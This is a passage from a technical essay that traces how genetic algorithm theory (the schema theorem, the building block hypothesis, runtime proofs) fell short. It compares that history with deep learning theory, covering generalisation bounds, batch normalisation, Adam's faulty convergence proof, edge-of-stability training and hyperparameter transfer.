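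Goldberg went further than Holland in his 2002 book, *The Design of Innovation*, complaining that the field had used simple genetic algorithms "as though they worked well. They do not." He dismissed criticism of the theory's foundations as a "favorite parlor game" and compared it to worrying that nobody has formally proved that aeroplanes fly. He thought the trouble with simple genetic algorithms was linkage, meaning how close together the bits of a building block are. Crossover is more likely to break up a block if the encoding scatters its bits along the string.

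Holland had seen this problem in 1975 and proposed an operator called inversion, which reverses the order of a stretch of the string while keeping track of what each bit means. Over many generations, bits that work well together were supposed to end up near one another. According to Burjorjee, practitioners did not find inversion useful. Goldberg instead advocated "competent" genetic algorithms, which have explicit mechanisms for learning which bits belong together, in some cases by using a statistical model. Burjorjee lists ten such algorithms, whose inventors include Goldberg and several of his collaborators.

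Linkage is a real problem, but it does not explain the Royal Road result. Every block in R1 consisted of adjacent bits, so the algorithm did not have to learn which bits belonged together, and it still took ten times as long as the hill climber. Holland's cohort algorithms were at least meant to fix the fault that Mitchell and colleagues had found.

### Did the defence change the subject?

Burjorjee argued that, strictly speaking, the building block hypothesis was meant to explain why the simple genetic algorithm works. If its defenders now held that the algorithm does not work well, they could treat the evidence against the hypothesis as irrelevant, but they no longer explained the successes that had made people want a theory. Goldberg did not consider that simple genetic algorithms might work well, but not in the way the hypothesis describes.

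*Towards a Sound Theory*, an earlier paper by Burjorjee, calls this change a "silent transition". Assembling building blocks was at first a description of what the simple genetic algorithm does, and later became a standard that it fails to meet. Burjorjee connects the change to two meanings of "genetic algorithm". The term can mean any procedure that repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates strings, or a procedure that assembles building blocks. Under the second meaning, genetic algorithms assemble building blocks by definition, so there is no hypothesis left to test.

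The new algorithms also kept most of the old assumptions. Because they learn the linkage, a block's bits no longer have to be neighbours, but good blocks still have to be common and combine well at every level.

Burjorjee is right that a better algorithm is not evidence about how the old one works. But researchers can reasonably use a failed explanation as a design goal if they say so, as Mitchell and colleagues did with their idealised algorithm. Competent algorithms could even help to test Burjorjee's main objection. If a program that explicitly looks for blocks finds them in many practical problems, and does better by combining them, then the assumptions about those problems are not so implausible. Even then, the simple genetic algorithm might not exploit the same blocks.

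Burjorjee's *Towards a Sound Theory* acknowledges that no satisfying theory of the algorithm's success existed. It mainly tries to remove an obstacle to finding one, the widespread belief that the simple genetic algorithm cannot spread a fit schema with only a few fixed bits if those bits are far apart. The paper argues from experiments that it can. If so, the algorithm is more powerful than the building block hypothesis suggests, and a programmer has less reason to worry about linkage. The schema theorem never ruled this out, since it gives only a lower bound on a schema's growth.

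### Exact models

In the early 1990s, Michael Vose and several colleagues began to build exact models of the simple genetic algorithm. In the preface to his 1999 book, which Burjorjee quotes, Vose explained that he used rigorous mathematics "so as not to inadvertently repeat myths or recount folklore". He left out core parts of the standard theory because he considered them unintelligible, irrelevant or impossible to justify. In 2003, Wright, Vose and Rowe wrote that the claims people traditionally made under the name of the building block hypothesis had "no basis in theory".

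One kind of exact model treats the whole population as the state of a Markov chain, as Rudolph's convergence proof did, and gives the probability of every possible next population. Even Mitchell's toy example, with four strings of eight bits, has about 183 million possible populations.

Another kind assumes an infinitely large population, so chance has no effect, and tracks the proportion of each possible string. For strings of L bits this takes 2^L equations. According to *Towards a Sound Theory*, calculating one generation takes on the order of 8^L steps, or 3^L with a faster method. The faster method needs about 3.5 billion steps for 20-bit strings and about 3 × 10^30 for the 64-bit strings of R1.

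These models are correct where the old theory was vague, but they make it difficult to learn why the algorithm succeeds. *Towards a Sound Theory* objects that mathematicians using the infinite model have tended to study the states where the population finally settles, although the improvement happens before then. A real population is also more likely to depart from the infinite one as the run gets longer.

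### A schema equation without a preference for short schemata

In Stephens and Waelbroeck's exact equation, a schema's proportion in the next generation depends on the current proportions of its left and right parts. The proportion of each part depends on those of its own parts one generation earlier, and so on down to single bits, which crossover cannot cut. They regard this hierarchy as a general form of the building block hypothesis, although it exists whether or not the parts are fit.

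They also replaced fitness with "effective fitness", the population's average fitness multiplied by the schema's growth factor over one generation. Suppose only two bits affect fitness, 11 and 00 have a fitness of 1, and 10 and 01 have a fitness of 0. If the two bits are at opposite ends of the string and every pair of parents crosses, 10 and 01 can permanently make up half the population. Selection eliminates these strings in every generation and crossover makes them again. Their ordinary fitness is 0, but their effective fitness is 0.5, the same as the population's average.

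Stephens and Waelbroeck use this definition to state a new schema theorem: schemata with above-average effective fitness become more common. This is true by definition, so Mühlenbein's complaint that the old theorem was almost a tautology applies even more strongly to the new one. The useful content is in the exact equation underlying the theorem.

The equation implies no general preference for short schemata. Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre checked this with simulations in *Schemata as Building Blocks*. They used 5,000 eight-bit strings, with fitness equal to the number of 1s, and counted pairs of 1s at each distance, adjusting for the number of positions each pair could occupy. Distance made essentially no difference without crossover, but with crossover, pairs became more common the further apart the two 1s were. The advantage of distant pairs grew for about six generations and then began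 to shrink.

The researchers then gave extra fitness to 1s that were close together, and crossover cancelled out the bias. Short pairs benefited from crossover only in a fully deceptive problem, in which two 1s score best at any two positions but a single 1 scores worse than two 0s. Eight-bit strings are very short, and the experiments do not show how well the algorithm solves problems. But they are good evidence about the effect of crossover itself and contradict Goldberg's description of building blocks as short.

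Later work also answered the objection that nobody could apply the schema theorem over several generations. White credits Riccardo Poli with a version that can be used recursively, and with successfully defending the theorem against every criticism White could find. Poli's version also covers genetic programming, in which the candidate solutions are computer programs.

### Proving how long a search takes

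In runtime analysis, researchers choose an algorithm and a class of problems, and prove how many fitness evaluations the algorithm needs before it first scores a best string. Doerr (2021) credits Ingo Wegener and his research group with establishing the field, in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*. By convention, an algorithm is efficient if its runtime is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the string length n. Exponential runtime is far worse, because it multiplies by a constant factor each time the string gets a fixed number of bits longer.

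Unlike the schema theorem, a theorem of this kind describes the quantity users care about, but it applies only to the algorithm and problems named in it.

Much of the work concerns OneMax, the problem of maximising the number of ones in a string, which was also Mitchell's first example. Every 1 raises the score, whatever the other bits are, so it is hard to think of an easier problem. Random-mutation hill climbing finds the best 10,000-bit string in about 91,000 evaluations on average.

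In *On the Analysis of the Simple Genetic Algorithm*, Oliveto and Witt proved that the simple genetic algorithm with overwhelming probability needs exponential time on OneMax if the population is no larger than n^(1/8−ε), where ε is any small positive constant. They later raised the limit to n^(1/4−ε). The proofs are for roulette-wheel selection and uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent at random.

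The theorem about roulette-wheel parents, from the start of the report, helps to explain this. It implies that selection raises the average fitness by the variance of fitness divided by its average. Suppose a small population of 10,000-bit strings averages 6,000 ones, with a variance of 10. Selection then raises the average by 10/6,000, or about 0.002 ones, per generation. If mutation flips one bit per string on average, the flipped bit is a 1 in 60% of cases and a 0 in 40%, so mutation lowers the average by 0.2 ones per generation. Crossover does not change the average. The population therefore gets worse. Selection is too weak to offset mutation because the strings are so similar in fitness that the roulette wheel gives them nearly equal chances of being selected.

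The theorem is very narrow because it covers only populations smaller than the fourth root of the string length, n. For strings of 10,000 bits, that means populations of fewer than ten. To cover the population of 128 that Mitchell and colleagues used on R1, the strings would need more than 268 million bits. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows. Doerr (2020) notes in *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* that it gives no explicit number for any particular length.

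Doerr proved an exponential lower bound for populations of any size, but only for a version without crossover. The remaining case is a large population with crossover, which is closer to what people use. The same arithmetic suggests trouble there too, because in a very large population whose bits vary independently, selection and mutation would balance when about two-thirds of the bits are 1. This rough calculation is not a proof, and it applies only to plain roulette-wheel selection. Practitioners often strengthen selection by rescaling fitness or selecting by rank.

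### When crossover provably helps on OneMax

Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, proved a much more favourable result for a different class of genetic algorithms. On OneMax, they are at least twice as fast as any evolutionary algorithm that creates new strings only by standard bit mutation, which flips each bit independently with the same probability. The result ignores terms that become relatively unimportant for long strings, and the genetic algorithm has to meet several conditions:

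- it uses uniform crossover, and then flips each bit with probability 1/n;
- it never prefers a worse string to a better one when choosing parents;
- it keeps the best strings from the old population and the offspring combined, and breaks ties in favour of strings with the fewest duplicates;
- its population and its number of offspring per generation are moderate.

The simple genetic algorithm does not meet the survival condition because its offspring replace the whole population, so Sudholt's theorem does not conflict with Oliveto and Witt's.

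The proof also explains the speed-up. Crossover can turn a mutation that is useless by itself into an improvement. Suppose mutation changes 110100 into 111000. The string gains one 1 and loses another, so its fitness stays at 3. The tie-breaking rule keeps both strings in the population. If they later become parents, uniform crossover takes the good bit from each with probability 1/4 and produces 111100, which has fitness 4.

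Such mutations are more common at higher mutation rates. Sudholt proved that the ideal rate rises from 1/n to about 1.618/n for an algorithm that keeps two strings and always breeds from the best. The schema theorem had encouraged the opposite advice, to keep mutation to a minimum.

The following figures for 10,000 bits use only the main term of each formula.

| Method | Main term | Evaluations for n = 10,000 |
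|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm with standard bit mutation only | e × n ln n | 250,000 |
| Sudholt's class with crossover, mutation rate 1/n | at most (e/2) × n ln n | 125,000 |
| Two-string algorithm at its ideal mutation rate | 1.19 × n ln n | 110,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | n ln n | 92,000 |

The hill climber is still the fastest on OneMax because it always flips exactly one bit, whereas standard bit mutation at rate 1/n flips none about 37% of the time. This does not contradict Sudholt's theorem, which shows that adding crossover to a common kind of evolutionary algorithm helps, not that genetic algorithms beat hill climbers. Nobody had proved that crossover helps on such a simple problem. Sudholt's experiments found similar advantages on Royal Road functions.

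Even these results took a long time to make precise. Oliveto, Sudholt and Witt (2022), in *Tight bounds on the expected runtime*, were still working on a standard genetic algorithm that replaces one string at a time. Earlier upper bounds had suggested that it benefits from populations and higher mutation rates, but upper bounds cannot establish which of two algorithms is faster, because the bound for one may be too pessimistic.

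A larger speed-up requires a less conventional algorithm. Doerr and Doerr (2015), in *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax*, analysed one that keeps a single string. In each round it makes several heavily mutated copies, picks the best, and crosses it with the original several times, taking most bits from the original. The best child replaces the original if it is at least as good. With well-chosen settings, the expected time on OneMax grows more slowly than n log n, which is impossible for any method that modifies one string at a time without a built-in bias.

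This shows that crossover can be valuable, but not for the reason Holland gave. Doerr and Doerr describe crossover here as repairing the damage from heavy mutation while keeping the mutation's occasional discoveries. The algorithm is not designed to combine especially fit parts. Doerr and Doerr also report that the algorithm outperformed hill climbers on several problems in other researchers' experiments.

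### Problems made for crossover

Crossover has a much larger advantage on some constructed problems. On Jump functions, fitness rises with the number of ones until only k zeros are left, then drops sharply for every string except the all-ones string. A search that relies on mutation usually has to flip the last k zeros at once. For 100 bits and k = 4, standard bit mutation does this about once in 262 million tries. If the population contains two strings whose four zeros are in different places, uniform crossover of the two produces the best string about once in 256 tries. However, it is difficult to keep two such different strings in the population.

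Watson designed problems closer to Holland's idea. Watson's *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem* describes one with exponentially many local optima for mutation but none when recombination is used, because recombination always provides a path along which fitness rises.

A later example is easier to follow. Watson, in *A Simple Two-Module Problem to Exemplify Building-Block Assembly Under Crossover*, divides a string into two halves of n bits, with i ones in the left half and j in the right. The fitness is

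R(i, j) × (2^i + 2^j),

where R(i, j) is a random number between 0.5 and 1, fixed for each pair i and j. If the left half is ahead, an extra 1 there nearly doubles the second factor, which is usually enough to overcome the noise. The search therefore soon fills one half with 1s. After that, improving the other half hardly matters. With n = 20 and a complete left half, going from 10 to 11 ones on the right raises the second factor by only 0.1%, and the random factor can easily cancel that. A hill climber gets stuck. But if one string has a complete left half and another has a complete right half, a cut in the middle produces the best string immediately.

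Watson ran a genetic algorithm with 400 strings in 20 groups, which exchanged a few members each generation. With crossover, the time to find the best string stayed low as n increased, while without crossover it grew roughly exponentially. For n = 60, Watson found no mutation rate at which the version without crossover succeeded within 2,000 generations.

The advantage disappeared when Watson shuffled the positions of the bits or used uniform crossover, because a single cut then no longer separated the two halves. Runs also failed when there were too few groups or too much migration, because all the groups could end up with the same half complete. So building blocks can give crossover a huge advantage, but in this problem they do so only if the encoding keeps each block together and the population stays diverse. Each block also fills half the string, so it is neither short nor low-order in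 Goldberg's sense.

Watson and Jansen later constructed a problem and proved that a genetic algorithm with two-point crossover solves it in polynomial time on average, while algorithms with only mutation need exponential time (*A building-block royal road where crossover is provably essential*, 2007). Sudholt objects that the structure inside each building block is complicated and artificial, and that the proof relies on a specially tailored population of several groups. The proof shows that such problems exist, but not how often they occur in practice. Other proofs cover a few cases that are less artificial, including finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

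Work in 2025 and 2026 has continued in the same way. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) analyses how diversity develops in a population that uses crossover. *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) deals with NSGA-III, an algorithm for problems with several competing goals. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) takes the type of algorithm that Doerr and Doerr studied on OneMax and analyses it on Jump functions. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max* (2026) proves an exponential speed-up on a single test problem for a method that evolves programs. More cases are being proved, but each result concerns particular algorithms and problems, and together they do not explain in general why genetic algorithms work.

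### Did the theory collapse?

The schema theorem of 1975 still holds, and researchers have since turned its inequality into exact equations. White thinks the dispute over the building block hypothesis led to unjust criticism of schema theory as a whole. He quotes Poli's 2001 complaint that people saw such theories as something to be "criticized to death or just be swept under the carpet".

The building block hypothesis also has true versions. Crossover combines good parts on Watson's problems, and Sudholt showed that it does so on OneMax, where each bit is a block. These versions include conditions on the algorithm and the problem that the original hypothesis lacked. A user with a new problem usually cannot tell whether it meets these conditions.

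"Collapse" is a fair word for what happened to the general explanation. Holland and Goldberg had offered one reason why genetic algorithms succeed across many different problems, and the evidence no longer supports it. The claim of near-optimal search was wrong. No equally general theory has replaced them, and Doerr and Doerr wrote in 2015 that the role of crossover "is still not very well understood". But the word wrongly suggests that the change was quick. Burjorjee still called the building block hypothesis the dominant explanation in 2008, 16 years after the hill climber outperformed the genetic algorithm.

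The theory had four separate faults, and correcting one would not have revealed the others. For example, someone could have checked every line of the schema theorem's proof without noticing the mistake about bandits or learning how the algorithm performs on R1.

- The schema theorem was true but concerned the wrong quantity. It gives a lower bound on the expected copies of a pattern, while users wanted to know whether the search would find better solutions.
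- The argument for near-optimal search contained a mathematical error, which researchers corrected about two decades after Holland's book.
- The building block hypothesis relied on strong assumptions about people's problems and encodings. Its supporters seldom stated these assumptions, and had no general way to check them.
- Researchers tested the hypothesis directly only after about 17 years, and the genetic algorithm then lost to a hill climber on a function designed to favour it.

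## Has deep learning theory failed in the same ways?

Theory about deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems, has failed in some of the same ways. It has produced true theorems that explain little, an incorrect proof about a very popular algorithm, and an explanation that became standard before anyone tested it. But researchers usually found these faults within a few years, and some of the theory has made correct predictions. The people who studied these cases were not comparing them with genetic algorithms, so the comparison is an inference.

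A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers, each feeding the next, with adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The length of the move depends on a setting called the step size, or learning rate. Training repeats this many times, usually with a small batch of examples at each step.

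### Bounds on the error on new data

A network's error on its training examples is easy to measure, but users care about its error on new data. A generalisation bound limits the difference. In the classical form, with high probability,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + complexity term.

The complexity term grows with the range of functions the network can represent and shrinks with the number of training examples. It suggests that a network with far more weights than training examples could memorise the examples and learn nothing useful. In practice, such networks often do well on new data.

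Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the classical account by training networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained each network once with the correct labels and once with random labels, which left nothing to learn. The results below are for training without regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage memorising, such as a penalty on large weights.

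| Network | Weights | Labels | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | correct | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | correct | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

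The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than with correct ones. On ImageNet, a larger collection of images, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks could even memorise labels for images made of random pixels.

The two Inception runs differ only in their labels. Classical complexity terms depend on what the network could fit, not on the labels it receives, so they are the same for both runs. With random labels, accuracy is 90 percentage points lower on new data than on training data, and the term must be at least that large for the bound to hold. It is therefore just as large with correct labels, where the real gap is 14 points. One popular term, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the best available function can match random labels, which is almost exactly what the experiment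 tested. These networks score about 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the bound useless.

Inception's accuracy on new data was about 86% without regularisation and 89% with it, so regularisation explains too little of the good performance to support the classical account. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 analysis of the puzzle, still describes an algorithm that generalises well without choosing from a simple class of functions.

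These bounds share the schema theorem's main fault in a milder form. They hold whether or not the network has learned anything, much as the schema theorem holds for every one of Radcliffe's 21 trillion encodings, so they cannot explain a difference between two runs that they treat alike. The fault is milder because the bounds concern the error that users care about, whereas the schema theorem concerns copies of a pattern.

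### Bounds that use the trained weights

After 2016, many researchers derived bounds that depend on the weights that training finds. Such a bound can differ between correct and random labels. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how several of these bounds change with the amount of training data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a set margin.

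With m training examples, the error on new data fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by about 63% but made the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds have √m in the denominator, but their numerators include measures of the size of the weights, which grew faster than √m. The experiment used batches of one example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

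Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence, the proof technique that all these bounds share. It bounds the gap between training error and true error for every function in a set at once, so the bound holds for whichever function training picks. A smaller set gives a tighter bound. They constructed examples, including a simple linear classifier, in which even the smallest reasonable set is too large. Even if the set contains only functions that training would really pick, all with at most 1% error on new data, the usual two-sided version of the technique cannot guarantee a gap below about 99%. This shows that a line of research could produce correct theorems indefinitely without explaining certain cases. It does not rule out informative bounds for networks trained with regularisation, or bounds from other techniques.

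A bound that is too large might still be useful if it were larger for networks that generalize worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 proposed measures this way, some taken from bounds and others from experience. They varied seven training settings, such as network depth and batch size, with three values for each. This gave 3^7 = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and more than 10,000 with repetitions and a second set of images. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of the networks under each measure with their order by the real gap. A correlation of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

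| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs of networks in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | 23% |
| Path norm, which combines weights along routes through the network | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, or how easily changes to the weights raise training error, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.484 | 74% |
| The real gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 | 86% |

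A coin toss would put half of the pairs in the right order, so the stretching bound was much worse than guessing. Its proof may still be correct. Proving that a gap is below some limit does not show that the gap falls when the limit does, just as the schema theorem's lower bound on growth does not predict growth.

The positive results also need careful interpretation. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked only network depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362, about the same as the path norm. They therefore also changed one setting at a time and averaged the correlations. The depth-only measure then scored 0.11, the path norm 0.311 and the adjusted sharpness 0.516, so sharpness seems to capture more than depth.

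Later tests were less encouraging. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, examined 24 measures and found that each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that a small change in training can greatly alter the path norm. With one training method, the norm started at about 100,000 and fell as the amount of data grew. With another common method, it was about 0.1 and rose and fall irregularly, although the network's error hardly changed. A well-regarded measure from another family gave nearly the same values for three sets of images of very different difficulty. Zhang and Louis report better results for a bound that considers functions rather than weights, though it cannot reflect how the choice of training method affects the result. They also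 cite a proof by Gastpar and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, that certain kinds of bounds cannot be tight everywhere for networks with so many weights.

### Why does batch normalisation work?

Engineers insert batch normalisation between the layers of a network. For each internal quantity, it subtracts the average over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, used it to match the accuracy of the best existing ImageNet network in 7% of the training steps.

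They credited this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". When training updates the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Batch normalisation was supposed to stabilise the distribution of those inputs. This became the standard explanation, although there was little direct evidence for it.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation by reintroducing the shift. They added random noise after each normalisation step and changed the noise's average and spread at every training step, which made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network without any normalisation. If batch normalisation helped by making inputs stable, the noise should have removed the benefit. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation,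 and much better than the one without. The same noise stopped an unnormalised network from training at all.

They also tried a broader definition of the shift. For each layer, they calculated the direction in which training would move its weights, both before and after updating the earlier layers. A large difference means that the layer's update was calculated for inputs that had since changed. Batch normalisation often made this difference larger. In one 25-layer network, the two directions were nearly identical throughout training without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalised network trained far better.

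Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so larger steps are safe. They found that early in training it made the gradient up to about 100 times more predictable along the direction of a step. They also proved that it makes the loss smoother under certain conditions. Other kinds of normalisation controlled the inputs less well but gave similar smoothness and performance.

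This case resembles the building block hypothesis in two ways. The explanation relied on an assumption that nobody had checked, and people treated the method's success as evidence for it. But the test came after three years instead of 17, and it was decisive without a simpler method having to outperform the original. Noise injection removes the supposed cause and leaves everything else in place, so it tests the explanation more directly than comparing a genetic algorithm with a hill climber does.

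Some new textbooks still teach the old explanation, eight years after it was refuted. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) both present covariate shift as the problem that batch normalisation solves. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) presents covariate shift and smoothing as complementary explanations, and describes smoothing as the easier one to test. Three textbooks are too few to show how common the old explanation is in new teaching material.

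Normalisation is also less essential than many engineers had thought. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced a related kind of normalisation in transformers, the type of network behind language models, with a simple S-shaped function that doesn't calculate averages or standard deviations. Performance stayed the same or improved.

### A faulty proof for the Adam optimiser

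Adam is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps a running average of the weight's recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v, and then makes the update

new weight = old weight − step size × m/√v.

Two settings, β1 and β2, control how slowly older values fade from the averages. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam with a proof that it converges. They claimed that, on a sequence of convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses, Adam's average loss would approach that of the best fixed choice of weights.

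*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) identified an error in Adam's original convergence proof. The proof assumed that the effective step, the step size divided by √v, never grows. In Adam it can grow, because v is a running average of squared gradients and can shrink as earlier large gradients lose weight.

The counterexample has a single weight x between −1 and 1. The loss at successive steps repeats in the order 3x, −x, −x. These add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. The table shows the moves in units of the step size, with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.1, once Adam's running average has settled.

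| Loss at this step | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 to the left | 1.05 to the left |
| −x | 1 to the right | 0.76 to the right |
| −x | 1 to the right | 0.97 to the right |
| Whole cycle | 1 to the left | 0.68 to the right |

Adam divides the large gradient by a number nearly as large, so one step in the right direction cannot make up for two in the wrong direction. Adam ends up at +1, the worst point in the range.

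Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected algorithm, AMSGrad, which uses the largest v so far, so a drop in v cannot increase the effective step. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, then found that the proof for AMSGrad was also faulty. Like Kingma and Ba's proof, it treated certain settings as equal when they were not. Tran and Le gave a new proof.

This barely affected Adam's popularity. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, report that people still use it more than AMSGrad, and that the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all chose settings to which the 2018 counterexamples apply. They also prove that some sequence of losses makes Adam fail for every constant choice of β1 and β2, even if no gradient is more than three times as large as another. The result extends to several related optimizers, including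 AdamW and Muon.

These counterexamples may matter little in practice. With GPT-3's settings of 0.9 and 0.95, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that Adam fails on their three-step example only if the large slope is between 2 and about 2.003, and the excess loss is then below 0.002 per step. The counterexamples also depend on fixing Adam's settings first and then finding a problem on which those settings fail. Heilman and Mohanty credit *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) with the result that, if the problem is fixed first, one can choose settings for which Adam converges. They also found gaps in that paper's proof of a separate claim about divergence, but they think the gaps can be repaired.

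Holland's bandit argument had the same fault, a mathematical error in a claim that an algorithm performs well. Both algorithms remained useful, which suggests that their users had never depended on the proofs. Even a correct proof for convex losses would have guaranteed Adam's users little, because a neural network's loss is not convex. Convergence theory also doesn't explain why Adam often beats plain gradient descent. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) offers evidence that Adam helps when different blocks of weights need very different step sizes, as they do in transformers. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still lists the reason for Adam's advantage on language models as an open question.

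### Training at the edge of stability

The textbook theory of step sizes starts from a loss shaped like a simple bowl, λx²/2, where λ measures how sharply the bowl curves. A step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x jumps from side to side and moves further from the bottom each time. For a loss with many weights, the relevant number is the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. If the sharpness never exceeds some limit L, then each step lowers the loss by at least

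η × (1 − ηL/2) × (length of the gradient)².

This guarantees progress as long as L is below 2/η, and the traditional advice is to choose a step size η small enough to meet that condition.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) measured the sharpness during training. It rose to 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01, and then hovered at or just above that value. At that step size, in a simple bowl with a sharpness of 210, the distance from the bottom would grow by 10% per step, or more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The networks, however, did not diverge. Their loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling in the long run.

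A smaller step restores the guarantee only temporarily. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the step size during a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and continued until it reached the new, higher threshold. If an engineer chose a safe step size from the sharpness measured at the start, the assumption would later fail because training had changed the sharpness.

The theorem about step sizes is correct, but the mistake was to assume that real training satisfies its condition. The building block hypothesis also relied on unchecked assumptions. However, the step-size theory erred on the side of caution by giving no guarantee for a procedure that worked, whereas the building block hypothesis predicted an advantage that did not appear. The original step-size experiments used all the training data at every step, which is not how companies train large models.

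Theorists have made good progress since then. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and proves why the sharpness settles close to the threshold. According to Simon and colleagues, a more general explanation is that the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness whenever it goes too high. Training can be described as a smooth path plus oscillations, and predictions of the path closely match experiments on realistic networks. It is less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place, as theorists have proofs for simplified networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. Work continues in papers such as *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

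### A theory that predicted well

The best step size for training a network depends on how large the network is. Finding it by trial and error takes little compute for a small network and a great deal for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used theory to avoid the search on large networks.

Here is a rough version of the argument for a single unit, which multiplies n inputs of size about 1 by weights and adds up the results. At the start, the weights are random and of size about 1/√n, so the contributions largely cancel and the sum is about 1 at any width n. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Adam moves each weight by about the step size at each step. With a step size of 0.001, each step changes the sum by about 1 with 1,000 inputs and by about 10 with 10,000. The step size therefore has to be ten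 times smaller in the wider network to have the same effect.

The full theory does this for every layer in the limit of infinite width. Each setting becomes a constant multiplied by a power of the width, and the theory determines the powers. Simon and colleagues explain that under all the useful choices, the network's internal features either stay frozen during training or continue to develop. Real networks depend on learning features, so the second outcome is the recommended one, and the theory provides a specific rule for reaching it, called the maximal update parameterisation.

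The rule predicts that the best constant for a narrow network will also be nearly the best for a wide one, which could easily have been wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this by training transformers of different widths on text from Wikipedia. The best step size fell as the networks became wider under the usual rules, but hardly changed under the new one. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one.

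No real network is infinitely wide, just as no genetic algorithm has the infinite population that Vose and others assumed. But unlike the genetic algorithm theory, this theory predicts something engineers want to know, and they can check the prediction at a few small widths before they rely on it. An earlier infinite-width theory, which described the mathematically much easier case of frozen features, made less useful predictions. Simon and colleagues report that it often greatly overestimates how much data a network needs.

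The success also has limits. The theory describes what happens as width grows without bound, so it does not establish how quickly the best settings stop changing, and the method's usefulness depends on that speed. Work in 2024 and 2025 found that a few statistics of the network that largely determine the best settings stabilise quickly in particular cases, but it did not prove this in general. Two competing rules for depth lead to different networks, and researchers do not yet know which is more important. Settings such as batch size need separate rules.

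### How researchers assess the field

Simon and 13 colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and compare it with mechanics in physics. Besides settings transfer and the edge of stability, they point to simplified networks whose training has an exact solution, and to regular patterns that appear across many different systems, such as the steady fall in loss as models grow. Nobody can yet calculate the rate of that fall in advance for realistic models. Simon and colleagues are optimists writing partly about their own results, but they call current understanding "primitive" and say that engineers still discover most training methods by trial and error and make little use of theory from day to day.

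The theory they expect would also differ from classical learning theory in that it would aim to predict average behaviour accurately rather than bound the worst case. This is a sensible response to bounds that were correct but uninformative, and it is close to what Altenberg wanted for genetic algorithms, which was theorems about the quantity that matters. But even a very accurate prediction of what usually happens is not a guarantee.

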